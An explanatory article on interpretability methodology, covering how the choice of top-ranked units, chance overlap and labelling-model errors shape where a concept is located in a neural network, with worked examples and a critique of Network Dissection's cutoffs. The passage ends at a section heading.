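# How the choice of top-ranked units and the quality of concept encoders affect where a concept is found in a neural network

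## How a concept is traced to units in a network

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through layers of arithmetic. Each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A unit is one position in such a list. It can be a neuron, a channel in an image network, or one coordinate of the vector that a language model computes for each word. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses "neuron" for all of these. A concept is a property that an input, or part of it, has or lacks, such as a noun being plural, a photograph showing a dog, or a request being harmful.

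Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, often claim that a concept sits in a particular set of units. Both this claim and the procedure that produces the set are called localization. Sajjad and colleagues mention two uses for a correct localization: reducing a model's bias by adjusting the units behind it, and shrinking a network by deleting units it can do without. But the set depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the network, above all on how many top-ranked units to keep and how well a second, learned model recognises the concept.

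### The procedure, on plural nouns

English verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the key to the cabinet is" and "the keys to the cabinet are". A language model predicts the next word from the words before it, so to get the verb right here, it has to keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural past the word "cabinet". In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) searched for the units that do this in Pythia-1b, an open language model with 16 layers of 8,192 neurons each, or 131,072 in all.

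To get inputs with and without the concept, they began by choosing 400 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. They used only nouns that the model processes as a single token (a word or piece of a word), so every later word is at the same position in both sentences. Otherwise, the plural sentence might be one token longer, and a unit that only tracks position would be mistaken for one that tracks plurality.

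Next they ran the sentences through the model and recorded every neuron's activation at the subject noun. They then gave each neuron a score for how strongly it is tied to the concept. The score was the neuron's activation multiplied by a gradient, which estimates how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if that activation rose slightly. They ranked the neurons by score. Turning a ranking into a set of units requires a cut, a rule for how many of the top units to keep. Yao and colleagues kept the smallest number that passed a check on the model's behaviour.

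The check has two parts, both run on sentences outside the original 400 pairs. Ablation switches units off, here by fixing each at its average activation, and a swap gives them the activations they had on the opposite sentence. Let G be the logarithm of the probability of the correct verb divided by that of the wrong one. Then

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{G-G_{\text{ablated}}}{G},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{G-G_{\text{swapped}}}{G-G_{\text{opposite}}}$$

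where G_opposite is the same quantity when the model reads the opposite sentence in full. The cut falls at the smallest k for which the top k neurons reach 50% on both measures. Testing every k would cost too much, so the team tested powers of two and interpolated.

The team also built a smaller set by hand from the fully trained model, with 18 neurons and one attention head (a component that copies information between word positions). Ablating this set cut G from 3.48 to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Swapping it changed G to −2.29, compared with −3.48 for the full opposite sentence, which gives a sufficiency of 83%. Ten of the neurons act at the subject and are plural detectors, with high activations on plural nouns and about the same activations on singular nouns as on words that are not nouns. A few candidates came from other methods and the team pruned the set by judgment, so the set does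 not come from a single ranking.

### Four ways to score a unit

Most studies use simpler scores. For each unit, m₁ and m₀ are the mean activations on inputs with and without the concept, s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations, and N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of inputs. The simplest score is the difference of means, m₁ − m₀. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) takes its absolute value, so a unit whose activation drops on plurals can rank as high as one whose activation rises. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) keeps the sign, which puts units whose activation drops at the bottom of the list.

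The t-statistic divides the difference by its statistical uncertainty:

$$t=\frac{m_1-m_0}{\sqrt{s_1^2/N_1+s_0^2/N_0}}$$

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) scored units this way on 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. The two scores can rank units differently. Suppose we compare 100 singular and 100 plural nouns. From singular to plural, unit A's mean activation rises from 0.5 to 2.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each group, and unit B's rises from 0.1 to 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Unit A ranks first by difference of means (1.5 against 0.5), but unit B ranks first by t-statistic (17.7 against 7.1).

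A third score comes from a probe, a classifier trained on the activations to predict whether the concept is present. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, and the score of unit n is the absolute value of its weight, |wₙ|. This weight also depends on the other units in the probe. When two units have nearly the same activations, a penalty on the sum of absolute weights (L1) tends to keep one and push the other's weight to zero, while a penalty on squared weights (L2) spreads the weight over both. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) combines the two penalties and states that their strength controls the final ranking, so the units a paper names depend partly on a setting of the probe that is not part of the network under study.

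Intersection over union (IoU) first turns each activation into on or off:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{inputs where the unit is on and the concept is present}}{\text{inputs where the unit is on or the concept is present}}$$

A unit counts as on when its activation exceeds a cutoff, often a percentile of its own activations. This cutoff is separate from the one that selects the top-ranked units, and it limits the scores a unit can reach. If a unit is on for 5% of words and only 1% of words are plural nouns, its intersection over union (IoU) with plural nouns cannot exceed 0.2, even if it is on for every plural noun.

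None of these scores is guaranteed to find the best set of units, because units can work in groups, and the ten best individual units may not make the best set of ten. Antverg and Belinkov point out that finding the best subset of a given size is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general. The 768 units in one layer of the model they studied can be ranked in 768! ways.

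### Where to cut the ranking

A cut by count keeps a fixed number of top-ranked units. Fan and colleagues kept 10, 30 and 50 of 768 units. They chose not to optimize the number because they wanted to compare sets of equal size across methods.

When the cut is a percentage, the number of units kept grows with the size of the network. AlKhamissi and colleagues took the top 1% for their main maps, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) does the same, then checks the result at 0.5% and 5%. Both borrowed the procedure from brain imaging, where the share is usually larger. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), for example, describes a language localizer that keeps the top 10% of voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain. One per cent of Pythia-1b's neurons is 1,310, more than thirty times the 42 that Yao and colleagues'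 rule kept at one point in training. Taking a fixed count or percentage also returns units for any concept, even one that the network does not represent.

A minimum score avoids this, since it keeps only units above a fixed value and may keep none. Researchers still have to justify the value, and one chosen for one score does not carry over to another. Most studies apply the minimum to each unit's score, while Yao and colleagues in effect apply it to how much the whole set of units changes behaviour.

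The last kind of cut uses a significance level and keeps each unit whose score would be improbable if the concept made no difference to it. Testing many units requires a correction, because at the 5% level about 6,550 of 131,072 units would pass by chance even if the concept affected none of them. The usual correction, published by Benjamini and Hochberg in 1995, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which the i-th p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and keeps the first i units. Under its assumptions about how the tests depend on one another, it limits the expected share of kept units that passed by chance to 5%. It does not protect against flaws in the inputs, such as plural sentences that are always longer. The kept set also grows with the data, because with four times as many nouns the t-values of units A and B would double even though the units had not changed.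 AlKhamissi and colleagues used a corrected 5% level to measure how selective each layer is, and the top 1% to choose which units to ablate.

No theory determines the right k, so the percentages in use are conventions. Researchers have no list of a network's plural units to check their choice against, and Fan and colleagues consider it impractical to create one, since different sets of units can learn the same concept. The best a study can do is report results for several values of k and show whether its conclusion holds for all of them.

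### Where learned models enter

Many localizations rely on a concept encoder, which is any learned function that links the concept to the units. There are three kinds, each used at a different step. Researchers use the probe to score units, and often again to check the ranking, when they train a classifier on the top units alone and treat its accuracy as proof that the ranking is good.

A labelling model first marks which inputs contain the concept. For plural nouns, this could be a part-of-speech tagger. For images, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes a concept as a function that gives each picture a value between 0 and 1. Human annotators supply a 0 or 1, while a model such as SigLIP, which matches images with text, estimates a probability. A labelling error puts an input in the wrong group, which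 changes the score of every unit.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) enters when activations are recorded, and it replaces the units themselves. It is a second network that rewrites a vector of activations h as a sum of a few learned features, called latents:

$$z=\text{TopK}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z-b_d$$

Here z holds the latents and ĥ is the reconstruction, which is trained to be as close to h as possible. TopK sets all but the k largest latents to zero for each word (this k is unrelated to the cut). The ranking and cut work as before, but on latents. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the 512-number vectors of Pythia-70m, a much smaller model from the same family as Pythia-1b. They found latents for plural nouns, and removing these from a plural subject made the model produce singular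 verbs. Latents for singular nouns had a weaker effect, and they conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. The plural detectors in Pythia-1b behave the same way, although Yao and colleagues did not use an SAE there. A search for "singular" units with a signed score may therefore find almost none, even in a model that handles singular subjects well.

False localization means attributing a concept to units that do not carry it. It can result from an error in any of the three encoders, errors in the data, or an unsuitable score.

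### From concept to units, and from unit to concept

The methods described so far start from a concept and look for the units that respond to it, which Sajjad and colleagues call neuron search. Concept search starts from a unit and looks for the concept it responds to. Yan and colleagues write this as a maximum over a list of candidate concepts, so the unit's label is the concept whose presence best matches its activations. Researchers can also read the inputs that activate the unit most. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this kind of reading to label neuron 4140 in layer 17 of a language model "plural nouns across languages". The neuron's examples include "EVs" and the Russian *sinimi*, a plural form of the word for deep blue. The label may be slightly too narrow, because *sinimi* is an adjective.

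Neuron search and concept search can give different answers about the same unit. One latent that Solinsky and Pakhomov examined responds to plural nouns for people, such as "children". A neuron search on sentences about people would return it as a unit for plurals, and only a concept search over more varied text would show that it is limited to nouns for people. They also describe a neuron that Dreyer and colleagues found in an image classifier, which responds to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. A concept search that allows one label per unit would record only one of these concepts.

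### Three separate claims

A paper that names plural units may be making any of three claims. The first is that the units are stable, meaning that the same ones are found when the data, random seed, encoder, method or cutoff for top-ranked units changes. Researchers usually measure stability by Jaccard overlap, the number of units two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them, and compare it with chance overlap, the overlap expected from random sets of the same sizes. The second claim is that the units carry the information, so that someone could tell singular from plural from their activations alone. The third is that the network uses the units, so that changing them changes the verbs it produces. None of these claims implies another.

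Units often encode information that the network does not use, and Antverg and Belinkov treat overlooking this as one of the two pitfalls they identify. Solinsky and Pakhomov found an example in Pythia-70m, where more latents mark plural nouns than affect the verb.

Damage after ablation is weak evidence about a particular concept, because some units matter to everything the network does. Yao and colleagues left one early group of neurons out of their test because ablating it damaged the model's performance in general. A common safeguard is to ablate the same number of random units for comparison. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that switching off 5,228 "grammar" neurons, 1.1% of the total, changed the part of speech of the predicted next word in 41.2% of cases on average, against about 3.6% for random neurons. This shows that the effect depends on which neurons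 are switched off, but the chosen neurons may simply be important for prediction in general, which most random neurons are not.

A flawed procedure can still select the same units in every run. If every plural sentence is one token longer, for example, it will keep returning the same position units. Different results between runs don't prove a set wrong either, because when many units carry the number of the noun, two runs can pick different ones and both be right. A set can also look stable while the way the network works changes. In Pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues' rule kept 21 neurons after 18,000 steps of training, all of them among the 42 it had kept at 8,000 steps. Yet during training, the model's main route from subject to verb moved from one attention head to another, and most of the top-ranked neurons moved with it.

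## What the cut and encoder errors do to a ranking: a worked calculation

In a real network the true units are unknown, so it is hard to tell how much of a result comes from the cut and how much from mistakes in the labels. Both effects can be calculated for an invented network whose true units are known. Suppose that this network has 10,000 units, that exactly 50 of them respond to dogs, and that a researcher wants to find these 50.

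### How the cut limits the result

Assume for now that the scores are perfect, so the 50 dog units take the top 50 places. A top-1% cut keeps 100 units, and only 50% of them are dog units. A top-0.1% cut keeps 10 units, all of them dog units, but these are only 20% of the dog units in the network.

| Cut | Units kept | Largest possible share of the set that is correct | Largest possible share of the 50 dog units found |
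|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 10 | 100% | 20% |
| Top 0.5% | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| Top 1% | 100 | 50% | 100% |
| Top 5% | 500 | 10% | 100% |

If T units carry a concept and the cut keeps k units, at most T/k of the kept units can be correct, and at most k/T of the carriers can be found. Both shares can reach 100% only if k equals T, which the researcher doesn't know. T can also differ between concepts. If 5 units respond to giraffes and 500 respond to outdoor scenes, a top-1% cut that keeps 100 units for each concept is at most 5% correct for giraffes and finds at most 20% of the outdoor units. Because both sets contain 100 units, the researcher can't tell from their sizes that outdoor scenes have a hundred times as many units as giraffes.

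### Two cuts of the same ranking

When a researcher cuts one ranking at two places, the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger one. If the sets have k₁ and k₂ units, with k₁ the smaller number, they share k₁ units and together contain k₂. Their Jaccard overlap is therefore

$$J=\frac{k_1}{k_2}$$

For the top 0.5% and the top 5%, this gives 50/500, or 0.1, whatever the data. Someone who saw only the 0.1 might conclude that the localization had failed, although both sets come from the same ranking.

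The top k₁ units of one ranking and the top k₂ of another can have an overlap of at most k₁/k₂, where k₁ is the smaller number. The 42 neurons that Yao and colleagues' rule kept in Pythia-1b could not have an overlap above 0.03 with a top-1% set of 1,310 neurons, even if all 42 were in it. The 21 neurons that the rule kept later in training have an overlap of only 0.5 with the earlier 42. When the sets differ in size, it helps to also report the share of the smaller set that lies inside the larger, which is 100% for the 21 neurons.

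### Overlap by chance

Two sets can also share units by luck. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, worked out how many for the related problem of choosing which measurements a classifier should use. Take a set of k units out of n and paint them black. Then draw k units at random from all n. Each drawn unit is black with probability k/n, so on average the two sets share

$$k\times\frac{k}{n}=\frac{k^2}{n}$$

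units. Two random sets of 100 from 10,000 share one unit on average. Two random sets of 100 from 768 share 13, and Antverg and Belinkov use this figure as the baseline for the 70 units that number in Spanish and number in French have in common. For three random sets of 100 from 768, the expected number of units common to all three drops to 1.7.

To turn this into a Jaccard overlap, let p = k/n be the share of all units that each set holds. The sets have about p²n units in common, and together they contain 2pn − p²n, because the shared units count only once. Dividing one by the other gives

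$$J_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{p^2n}{2pn-p^2n}=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, derived the general version for sets of different sizes, p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂). They were testing whether two bird species live on the same islands more often than chance would explain. The formula is exact if each unit enters a set independently, and a close approximation for large sets of fixed size.

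Chance overlap is 0.005 for a top-1% cut, 0.026 for 5%, 0.053 for 10% and 0.33 for 50%. An observed overlap of 0.1 is about twenty times chance at a 1% cut and about twice chance at a 10% cut. This matters for studies that vary the cut, such as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which reports testing cuts from 0.05% to 5%. Chance overlap grows a hundredfold over that range.

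Kuncheva proposed an index that removes the effect. It subtracts the chance value from the number of shared units r, and divides by the largest value this difference could have:

$$I=\frac{r-k^2/n}{k-k^2/n}$$

Identical sets score 1 and random sets score about 0, whatever their size. The 70 shared units of Spanish and French give (70 − 13)/(100 − 13), or 0.66. For more than two sets, Kuncheva averages the index over all pairs. *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) extends this average to sets of varying size and takes a scale from research on agreement between raters, in which values above 0.75 are excellent and values below 0.4 are poor. The Jaccard overlap is not corrected for chance, so it tends to rise with the size of the sets even when the selection is random.

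An overlap above chance can still be small. If two top-1% sets from the imaginary network share 5 of their 100 units, luck is an unlikely explanation, since two random sets would share 5 or more in fewer than one of 200 tries. But the other 95 units in each set differ, and Kuncheva's index is only 0.04. A significant overlap shows that the two runs have something in common, but not that they found the same units.

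### Units close to the cut

Each unit's score also varies a little when the researcher repeats the measurement with new photographs. Suppose this noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the runs are independent, and the cut is a fixed score c. A unit with average score μ then passes the cut in one run with probability Φ((μ − c)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The probability of passing in both of two runs is the square of that.

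| Average score of the unit | Passes in one run | Passes in both of two runs |
|---|---|---|
| One σ below the cut | 16% | 3% |
| Exactly at the cut | 50% | 25% |
| One σ above the cut | 84% | 71% |
| Two σ above the cut | 98% | 96% |

So even a unit that deserves its place by a full σ fails to appear in both sets 29% of the time.

The effect on the whole set depends on how many units are near the cut. Nogueira and colleagues proved that the average number of units two runs share equals the average set size minus the sum of the variances of each unit's selection. For a unit that passes with probability q, this variance is q(1 − q). It is zero if the unit always passes or always fails, and highest, at 0.25, if the unit is exactly at the cut.

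Suppose 40 units always pass the cut, 120 sit exactly at it and pass half the time, and the rest always fail. An average run keeps 40 + 60 = 100 units. The variances add up to 120 × 0.25 = 30, so two independent runs share about 100 − 30 = 70 units and have a Jaccard overlap of about 70/130, or 0.54. If 80 units always pass and 40 sit at the cut, the average run still keeps 100 units, but two runs share about 90 and the overlap rises to 0.82. Many units near the cut therefore make the set unstable even when the top units pass every time. In the first example, raising the cut just enough to exclude the 120 borderline units would give an overlap of 1 from the same data. Listing how often each unit passes would identify the 40 that always do, which a single overlap figure cannot show.

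Kuncheva's own data contain an example of this. She ran a selection procedure ten times on emails described by 57 features, adding one feature at a time to a spam classifier. When she estimated the quality of each candidate from 100 random splits of the data, all ten runs chose the same first feature, the frequency of the dollar sign. Agreement dipped from the second feature on. With only 10 splits per estimate, the estimates were noisier and the runs agreed less overall.

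A percentage cut ignores gaps in the scores and can make a wide set look more reliable than a narrow one. If the 10,000 scores follow a bell curve, the band within a tenth of a standard deviation of the cut contains about 7 units when the top 0.1% are kept, 54 at 1% and 207 at 5%. These cuts keep 10, 100 and 500 units, so the number of borderline units falls from about 70% of the number kept to about 40%. Chance overlap also rises. Both changes increase the Jaccard overlap as the cut widens, although the scores are no more accurate.

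### Labelling errors that are random

The labels have been correct so far, but now a labelling model decides which of the researcher's 2,000 photographs show a dog. A dog appears in 100 of them (5%). The model finds 90 of these 100, a sensitivity of 90%, and wrongly reports a dog in 95 of the other 1,900, a false-positive rate of 5%. It labels 94.75% of the photographs correctly, but only 90 of the 185 it labels "dog" contain one.

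Two quantities describe how clean the groups are. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of photographs with the label "dog" that do contain one, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of those without the label that don't:

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{90}{185}=0.486,\qquad \text{NPV}=\frac{1805}{1815}=0.994$$

A unit has a mean activation of m₁ on dogs and m₀ on everything else. Suppose that the errors are random, in the sense that they are unrelated to anything else the units respond to. The 95 false positives then activate a unit as much as any other photograph without a dog, and the 10 missed dogs activate it as much as any other dog. The unit's expected means in the two groups are

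$$\tilde m_1=\text{PPV}\,m_1+(1-\text{PPV})\,m_0,\qquad \tilde m_0=(1-\text{NPV})\,m_1+\text{NPV}\,m_0$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the score that the researcher sees:

$$\tilde m_1-\tilde m_0=(\text{PPV}+\text{NPV}-1)(m_1-m_0)\approx 0.48\,(m_1-m_0)$$

Research on learning from faulty labels uses the same model, in which each observed group is a mixture of the two true groups. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) writes the mixing shares as α and β, and *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) interprets these shares as the error rates among the observed labels, which here are 1 − PPV and 1 − NPV. Both require the two shares to add up to less than 1. Otherwise the factor would be zero, which would erase the ranking, or negative, which would reverse it.

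Every unit's score shrinks by the same factor, so on average the order stays the same. If the noise were small enough, a cut by count or percentage would return the same units, but a cut by minimum score would not. If the researcher had set the minimum at 0.5 with human labels in mind, a unit with a true difference of 1 would now score 0.48 and drop out.

The factor also depends on how common the concept is. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, it is 0.85 for a concept in half of all photographs and 0.15 for one in 1% of them. The second figure is lower because false positives outnumber real cases when the concept is rare. Scores for rare and common concepts are therefore hard to compare, even when the same model labeled both.

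Some other scores, such as the area under the curve (AUC), also keep the order. The AUC is the probability that a unit is more active on a random dog photograph than on a random photograph without a dog. Its distance from 0.5, the value for guessing, shrinks by the same factor, so an AUC of 0.90 becomes 0.69. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits a 2015 paper with showing that, in training, maximizing the AUC on labels with such errors leads to the same classifier as maximizing it on correct labels.

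The effect on the t-statistic is less simple, because the t-statistic also divides by the spread within each group. Mixing dogs with other photographs increases that spread, most of all for the units that separate them best. For two units whose true differences are 1 and 2.5 standard deviations, the better unit's t-statistic is 2.5 times as large as the other's with correct labels, but only 1.8 times as large with this labelling model. The scores at the top of the ranking are therefore closer together, and the same amount of noise can reorder them more easily.

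### Labelling errors with a pattern

Real labelling models tend to make systematic mistakes. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 photographs (10%) show a wolf, that no photograph shows both a dog and a wolf, and that all 95 false positives are wolves. This changes which photographs are false positives, but the sensitivity, false-positive rate, PPV and NPV stay the same as before.

| Photograph shows | Total | Label "dog", random errors | Label "dog", wolf errors |
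|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| A wolf | 200 | 10 | 95 |
| Neither | 1,700 | 85 | 0 |
| All photographs | 2,000 | 185 | 185 |

Compare a dog unit, with an activation of 1 on dogs and 0 on everything else, with a wolf unit that has an activation of 1 on wolves and 0 on everything else. The dog unit's score is the share of dogs among the 185 photographs with the label minus the share of dogs among the 1,815 without it. The wolf unit's score is the same calculation for wolves:

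$$\text{dog unit: }\frac{90}{185}-\frac{10}{1815}=0.481,\qquad \text{wolf unit: }\frac{95}{185}-\frac{105}{1815}=0.456$$

With correct labels, the dog unit would score 1 and the wolf unit −0.11, since the wolf unit is inactive on dogs and active on 200 of the 1,900 other photographs. Random labelling errors would change the wolf unit's score to −0.05. The wolf errors raise it to 0.46, compared with 0.48 for the dog unit. If the wolf unit's activation were about 6% stronger (0.481/0.456 = 1.056), it would rank first, and a researcher who kept only the top unit would report a wolf unit as the place where the network represents dogs.

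The wolf unit can overtake even if only half of the false positives are wolves and the rest show neither animal. It then scores 0.17 and has to respond 2.8 times as strongly to do so. Differences of that size between units are plausible, since activations have no common scale. Dividing by the spread, as the t-statistic does, would lower the score of a unit whose responses are merely large and erratic, but a wolf unit with a clean response would still rank high.

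### What more data can repair

The noise in each score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of photographs, so each score approaches its expected value as the sample grows. Larger samples therefore lead to the correct ranking only if the expected values are in the right order.

Random labelling errors don't change which unit has the higher expected score, but they make the weaker unit more likely to rank first in a finite sample. Suppose two dog units have true differences of 1.0 and 0.9, and the activations of each vary independently around their means with a standard deviation of 1. With 2,000 photographs and correct labels, the weaker unit ranks first about 25% of the time. With the labelling model's labels, this rises to about 33%, because the gap between the expected scores falls from 0.1 to 0.048. The noise also falls, because the "dog" group grows from 100 photographs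 to 185, but it falls by less than the gap does. About 2.4 times as many photographs bring the rate back to 25%, and with 200,000 the weaker unit almost never ranks first. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) draws the same distinction for training classifiers, where the objective under random label noise remains consistent with the clean one but impure labels can still affect what a model learns from finite data.

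With wolf errors, more photographs can make the result worse. If the wolf unit responds 20% more strongly than the dog unit, its expected score is 0.55 and the dog unit's is 0.48. With 2,000 photographs, the wolf unit ranks first roughly 70% of the time, and noise sometimes puts the dog unit first. With 200,000 photographs, the wolf unit ranks first almost every time. Adding photographs doesn't change the expected scores, because the labelling model makes the same mistake on every new batch.

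Repeating the search on new photographs therefore can't expose the error. Switching to a second encoder can expose it, provided that the second encoder doesn't also confuse wolves with dogs. A person can also find the error by checking the labels, because a random sample of 50 photographs that the original encoder labelled "dog" would contain about 26 wolves.

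## Object detectors in image classifiers: the cutoffs of Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) set out to count the units in an image classifier that detect something a person would recognize, such as a lamp or a bicycle wheel. People had drawn all of their labels except the colours, which avoided most errors like the one in the worked calculation, where the labelling model mistook wolves for dogs. Many later studies of image units build on their method, which depends on two numbers the team chose: an activation cutoff at each unit's top 0.5% and a minimum score of 0.04.

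### From pixels to a label

The units are channels of convolutional networks. A channel applies the same small filter at every position of a picture, so it produces a coarse grid of activations instead of a single number. Each value corresponds to one region of the picture, so the grid shows where the unit is active.

The labels come from Broden, which the team assembled from five existing data sets. Most of its labels mark individual pixels, but a texture or scene label applies to the whole picture. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden has 1,197 labels with at least ten pictures each. Each colour appears in 59,250 pictures on average, each object in 491 and each scene in 38.

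Bau and colleagues run the network on all of these pictures. For each unit, they set the activation cutoff at the value that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every picture. They then enlarge each unit's grid of activations to the size of the labelled picture by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages. A pixel counts as on if its value in the enlarged grid reaches the cutoff.

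Network Dissection scores how well a unit matches a concept by their IoU, counted in pixels instead of whole inputs. It adds up the pixels over all images that have at least one label from the concept's category, so an object concept is scored on every image with an object label. Each unit is labeled with its highest-scoring concept and counts as a detector if that score exceeds 0.04. Network Dissection summarizes a layer by its number of "unique detectors", which is the number of different concepts for which the layer has a detector.

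To test the labels, the team showed people 15 pictures for each unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. These figures cover only units that people could interpret. The raters also saw only the most active regions, so the test didn't measure what a unit responds to more weakly.

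### One unit, two labels

In an invented data set of 1,000 pictures with 10,000 pixels each, dogs cover 80,000 of the 10 million pixels (0.8%). With the cutoff at the top 0.5%, a unit is on at 50,000 pixels, and 20,000 of these lie on dogs. The number of pixels where the unit is on, a dog is shown, or both is 50,000 + 80,000 − 20,000 = 110,000. The IoU is 20,000/110,000, or 0.18, which is high enough for the unit to count as a dog detector even though 60% of the area where it is on shows something else.

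If the researcher loosens the activation cutoff to the top 4%, the unit is on at eight times as many pixels, and many of the new ones are brown but don't show a dog.

| Activation cutoff | Pixels on | On and dog | On and brown | IoU with "dog" | IoU with "brown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Top 4% | 400,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

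The label changes from "dog" to "brown", although the network is the same. At the looser cutoff, dogs are still about 19 times as common where the unit is on as in the data set as a whole, and brown is only 5 times as common. Brown still has the higher IoU because IoU also depends on how similar the unit's active area and the concept's area are in size. It cannot exceed the smaller area divided by the larger. With the cutoff at the top 0.5%, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels cannot reach the minimum score of 0.04, even if the unit is on only within that concept. Brown covers 15% here, so the unit could not have been labeled a brown detector at the tight cutoff. Loosening the activation cutoff therefore also changes which concepts can reach the minimum score.

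### The same change in real networks

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied the activation cutoff from the top 0.25% to the top 4% in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the study. They tested the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places. They found fewer objects at cutoffs below 0.5%, while more units received labels for colours, textures and large regions at cutoffs above it. One of their example units is selective for paintings and another for horses, but at loose cutoffs "brown" is the best label for both. They chose 0.5% because it reveals such fine-grained preferences. This choice is reasonable for finding object detectors, but it makes the method tend to find objects rather than colours.

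La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, repeated the test on 100 units with cutoffs from the top 0.5% to the top 50%. They labelled units with short formulas such as "black OR blue OR sky" instead of single concepts, a method Mu and Andreas introduced in 2020. Wide ranges again favoured colours, and narrow ones favoured objects. La Rosa and colleagues conclude that units recognize different concepts at different activation levels.

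La Rosa and colleagues considered whether the size of the concepts could explain the result, and rejected this for three reasons. First, a looser cutoff also increases the overlap with small concepts. But it increases the union as well, and in the invented example the IoU falls even though the overlap with dogs triples. Second, colours and objects have similar average areas but change in opposite directions. If these are areas within a picture, however, they don't account for how many pictures have the label, and in Broden an average colour appears in about 120 times as many pictures as an average object. The third reason is stronger. When they took equally large ranges from the bottom of the activations instead of the top, they got a different mix of labels, which a difference in size alone can't explain.

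Their main experiment also partly supports their reading. They sorted each unit's non-zero activations into five clusters, from weakest to strongest, and searched for the best formula for each cluster. In ResNet18, a more modern classifier, 93% of the weakest clusters received a vague label such as "black OR blue OR grey", compared with 37% in the second cluster, 1% in the third and none in the top two. Untrained networks received such labels at every level, so the weakest activations probably carry no specific concept. In another network, whose activations can be negative, the vague labels were most common in the middle cluster, where activations are close to zero.

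A unit can therefore respond to something specific well below its top 0.5%. One example unit responds to streets at several activation levels, in increasingly specific settings as the activation rises. Another responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels. The team judged by hand that about 15% of 128 units had related concepts at all five levels, though they warn that this judgment is subjective. Masking the activations in one cluster at a time changed between 9.7% and 13.8% of the network's predictions, compared with 12.9% when they masked only the top 0.5%. So the network uses activations that Network Dissection ignores, and a label from the top 0.5% describes only part of what a unit does.

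### Is 0.04 too low?

Bau and colleagues write that a different minimum IoU would change the number of detectors but not the order of the networks. They don't give the counts at other values or explain why they chose 0.04. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) objects that a cutoff of 0.04 is surprisingly low, and that even the best example units in the original paper reach an IoU of only 0.3. He concludes that the evidence for concepts in single units is weak.

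In the invented data set, the dog unit passes the IoU cutoff of 0.04 if it is on at just over 5,000 dog pixels, since 5,000/(50,000 + 80,000 − 5,000) is exactly 0.04. Those pixels make up 10% of the area where the unit is on, so an IoU of 0.04 does not mean that a unit is right 4% of the time. A unit that was on at random pixels would cover about 400 dog pixels, so passing takes more than twelve times the overlap expected by chance. The highest possible IoU is also often far below 1. It is 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of the pixels. The cutoff is therefore less lenient than it looks, but a unit can still pass when 90% of the area where it is on shows something else. It is generous to call such a unit a "detector", and Freiesleben is right that the choice of cutoff needed a reason.

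He also mentions that up to 37 units in one ResNet match "airplane", which he treats as evidence against the idea that one unit stands for one concept. But this count depends on the same lenient minimum. Zhou and colleagues report that some bus and airplane detectors in the best networks score above 0.25, and a minimum of 0.25 would leave far fewer airplane units.

His other objection, that a match does not show that the network uses the unit, doesn't depend on the minimum score. He cites a later experiment in which removing units had little effect on overall performance but reduced performance on individual classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

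The score of the best label out of 1,197 also tends to be too high, because it is the highest of many noisy scores. This matters most for labels with few pictures, such as scenes. A simple remedy is to choose the label using half of the pictures and calculate its score on the other half. Yan and colleagues have since derived guarantees for estimates of this kind.

### Comparisons between networks are safer than counts

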